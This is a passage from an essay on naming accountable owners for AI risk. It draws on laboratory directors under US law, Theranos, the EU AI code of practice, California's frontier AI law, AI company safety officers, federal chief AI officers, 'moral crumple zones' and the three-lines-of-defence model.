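Some interviewees have proposed a model for AI that is more familiar to hospital staff, the laboratory director. The Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments, a US law of 1988, require any laboratory that carries out more than the simplest tests on patients to have a director with specified qualifications. The director answers for the competence of the staff, the quality checks and the accuracy of the results. Directors may delegate tasks but remain responsible for ensuring that they are done properly. One person can direct no more than five such laboratories, and since the end of 2024 directors have had to visit each one at least twice a year.

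The comparison with a risk score is good because a blood analyser can also keep running while its results get worse. However, not every American laboratory has a qualified director. Most of the country's testing sites perform only simple tests, such as dipping a strip in urine, and the law exempts them from the rules on qualifications. A similar exemption for AI would have to separate simple tools from risky ones, which is harder when a vendor can change a tool with an update.

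The law also gives directors an outside check that most AI owners lack. Several times a year, an outside organisation sends the laboratory samples whose correct results it already knows, and the laboratory has to test them and report back. Neglect tends to come to light this way even if nobody complains. If the laboratory loses its certificate, its director can't run another laboratory for two years. A regulator could send hospitals invented patient records in the same way. That would catch a coding error like the one in the British heart-risk calculator, but it wouldn't reveal drift, which depends on how the hospital's own patients and habits have changed.

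There is little evidence that directors make results more accurate. The law introduced directors' duties, inspections and outside testing together, so their effects are hard to separate. When the congressional auditor GAO examined the system in 2006, it found too little data to tell how common serious quality problems were.

The blood-testing company Theranos shows how little the role of laboratory director can amount to. Adam Rosendorff, one of its directors, testified at the trial of the company's founder, Elizabeth Holmes, that he had repeatedly raised doubts about the accuracy of its tests. He lacked the power to fix the problem and resigned in 2014. His replacement, a dermatologist who met the legal requirements, told the court he had spent only a few hours on the job over many months. Inspectors eventually found serious faults, and regulators moved to close the laboratory in 2016, but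 only after a newspaper had questioned the company's technology. The rule on regular visits came later and would have made it harder to have a director who was rarely there.

### What the new AI rules require

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, contains the most detailed rules on who should answer for an AI company's risks. It helps companies that make the most capable models to comply with the AI Act. Under its commitment on "systemic risk responsibility allocation", a company divides the work into four roles:

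| Role | Who might hold it |
|---|---|
| Oversight | A committee of the board |
| Ownership of the risks | Executives who run research or products |
| Support and monitoring | A chief risk officer who doesn't also run research or products |
| Assurance | A head of internal audit |

The company must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. This is unusual, since even the British banking rules leave resources to the firm. The code is voluntary, though a company that doesn't sign it has to show in some other way that it complies with the law. The code covers only large-scale risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model.

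California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, is much less specific. Large developers must publish a safety framework and describe, among other things, the internal governance practices that ensure they carry it out, but they don't have to name anyone responsible for it. An earlier bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have made developers designate senior staff to ensure compliance. The new law requires large developers to let employees report dangers anonymously and to pass those reports to officers and directors every quarter. That could help executives in the position of the 737 MAX's chief engineer, who didn't hear what his staff knew.

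Both sets of rules are recent, and there is no good evidence yet on whether either has prevented harm. A company can satisfy much of the European commitment with an organisation chart. To learn more, the European Commission would have to ask whether the chief risk officer had ever delayed a launch, and what happened next.

### Posts at the AI companies

The leading developers had started to name decision-makers before these rules took effect. Anthropic's policy creates a Responsible Scaling Officer to oversee how the company carries it out. In the versions in force in 2025, this officer and the chief executive jointly decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI's 2025 framework leaves the final decision to the chief executive or a designee, with advice from an internal safety group and oversight by a board committee. Google DeepMind relies on internal councils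 and doesn't single out one post. In a draft from early 2025, xAI said it intended to appoint a "risk owner" for each main danger.

Some of these arrangements fit the definition of a named owner better than others. A chief executive has plenty of authority but can't follow every test and has the most to gain from a launch. Anthropic gave its post in 2024 to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was also its chief science officer. He was well placed to understand the risks. Under the European code, however, someone who runs research can own a risk but can't also be the independent monitor.

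A decision-maker also depends on other people's work. In December 2025 OpenAI was advertising for a head of preparedness, the person who leads the testing behind its framework. While such a post is empty, the chief executive still answers for the launch but may have less to base the decision on.

There is little outside evidence about how well the posts work. In October 2024 Anthropic reported small lapses in following its own policy, including a set of tests finished three days late. This suggests that someone was checking dates against the plan, which no one at the imagined hospital did in two years. But the company was reporting on itself, and lateness is easier to admit than a poor decision.

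The posts also cover only their own company. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, credits the companies' policies with naming decision bodies and committing firmly to hold back unsafe models. But the policies have no clear response to harm that crosses organisations, such as a cyberattack that disables safety procedures in biology laboratories. Preparing for that would cost a company money and mostly benefit others, so each has a reason to wait. Mengesha suggests that a public authority keep a registry in which companies, cloud providers and government agencies record in advance what each would do in a given emergency. The authority could then look for gaps, much as a bank's responsibilities map is meant to reveal them.

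### Chief AI officers in the US government

American federal agencies have had named officials for AI longer than most companies have. In December 2020, a presidential order required agencies to name officials responsible for carrying out its AI principles and to list their uses of AI. Three years later, GAO examined the lists from 20 agencies and found only five complete. The gaps matter because officials can do little about the risks of systems they don't know their agency runs.

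In March 2024 the White House budget office told each agency to appoint a chief AI officer. The Trump administration kept the post when it rewrote the guidance in 2025. The officer coordinates the agency's use of AI, manages its risks, and can exempt a system from some of the required safeguards with a written justification. Many of the first officers already had another job, often as head of information technology or data.

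The Department of Homeland Security appointed its officer early, in 2023. In January 2025 its inspector general credited the department for this and for issuing guidance, but found that it had never written a plan to carry out its 2020 AI strategy and still needed better oversight of privacy and civil rights. The officer had been in place for little more than a year, so the audit may have come too soon to judge the effect of the appointment. Still, the audit shows that an agency can fill the post and leave much of the work undone. No audit has compared similar agencies with and without an officer, and none can now because the rule applied to nearly all of them at once.

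### Owners without a budget or a veto

Hospitals are at an earlier stage. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026), which is based on discussions with health systems and other experts, says that clear accountability for each AI tool is essential and often missing. An American Medical Association article, *To implement health AI, first decide who's accountable* (Justice, 2025), similarly calls accountability the first step, then lists eight executives who often belong to the leadership group, from the chief medical officer to the general counsel. A hospital that only formed such a group would have a committee but no one person answerable, like many of the companies and hospitals in the surveys.

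The most common complaint about naming an owner is that the organisation will choose someone without real power, like the ethics staff in Ali and colleagues' study or the laboratory director who left Theranos. Managers may prefer such an owner, because the appointment looks responsible and requires almost nothing from them.

Under the British rules, only the most senior decision-makers can hold the listed responsibilities, so the person who answers for a task usually has some control over its budget. The PRA also asks firms which senior manager will deal with a particular problem it has found, which makes the duty narrow enough to follow. In a hospital, the executive who can fund the accuracy check would answer for it, rather than the analyst who runs it. The weakness is that an executive this far from the work, with 40 tools to answer for, may know as little about any one of them as Boeing's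 chief engineer knew about MCAS.

### Blame for the nearest person

*Moral Crumple Zones*, a 2019 paper by the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish, argues that when an automated system fails, a human operator who had little control over it can take the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. The title compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of Elish's examples is the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after the plane's speed sensors iced up, and pilots who were used to automation suddenly had to take over in confusing conditions. Much of the public discussion focused on their mistakes.

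The aftermath of the Uber crash in Tempe fits her argument well. In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. They later charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The operator had broken a clear rule about phones, so she bore some of the blame. But it was Uber that had switched off Volvo's automatic braking, removed the second operator and left the division without a safety manager.

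A hospital could easily do the same thing by making a nurse or doctor "responsible" for catching a risk score's errors. The English clinicians who spoke to Nouis and colleagues already felt liable for systems they couldn't inspect. Elish's argument is strong against naming the person nearest to the machine, but weaker against naming someone who controls it. The test of reasonable steps also offers that person some protection, because a manager isn't liable merely for being in charge when something breaks. Abarca lost his case over specific things he could have done, such as questioning the letter. An owner can't reasonably be expected to take a step they have no power to take, though proving this after an accident may be expensive.

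### Colleagues who step back

Once a task has an owner, other people may stop thinking about it, as some of the product teams that worked with those ethics staff did. This harms cross-cutting duties, which need those people to keep contributing.

The banking evidence is reassuring about senior managers but less clear about other staff. Most firms in the PRA's survey thought individual accountability complemented the board's shared responsibility, although a few reported some tension. UK Finance found less evidence of change among staff below the senior managers. Britain tried to address this by giving nearly all financial staff their own basic conduct rules, which the current reforms would keep.

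An organisation can also define the owner's job to include what others contribute. Joyce and colleagues suggest that each clinical AI tool have a business owner who knows the ward and a technology owner who knows the software, even if a vendor supplies it. This could become shared responsibility again if each owner assumed the other was checking accuracy, so Joyce and colleagues would have the hospital record who makes the final decision on safety. A responsibility agreement could do the same for the vendor's part.

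### Three lines of defence

In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023), AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett proposed that AI companies adopt the three lines of defence used by banks instead of relying on a single owner. Researchers and product teams would be the first line, specialists in risk, law and compliance the second, and internal auditors the third. The auditors would report directly to the board.

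Schuett argues mainly that each line can expose gaps another has left. A single owner has no such backup and can also hide bad news. The third line's independence matters most where the incentive explanation applies, because an auditor who reports to the board has less to lose from an unwelcome answer than the executive who wants to launch.

Banks used the three lines of defence model before 2007, but it didn't prevent the crisis. The parliamentary commission that recommended naming senior managers thought the model had blurred responsibilities and promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security", and that risk and audit staff lacked the standing to challenge the people who brought in the money. Schuett acknowledges that there is little good evidence of how well the model works. Another reason for caution is the volunteer's dilemma finding that extra checkers can reduce everyone's effort.

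British banks now combine the two. The chief risk officer and the head of internal audit are both on the list of senior managers, so someone answers for each line. The European code does something similar for AI companies, though without personal liability. A hospital could make an executive answer for the quarterly accuracy check and have a separate team confirm that it took place. Joyce and colleagues recommend that, where possible, the teams that install and oversee a tool have no members in common. A large university hospital can probably manage this, but at a small hospital the only person who understands the score may have to do both jobs.
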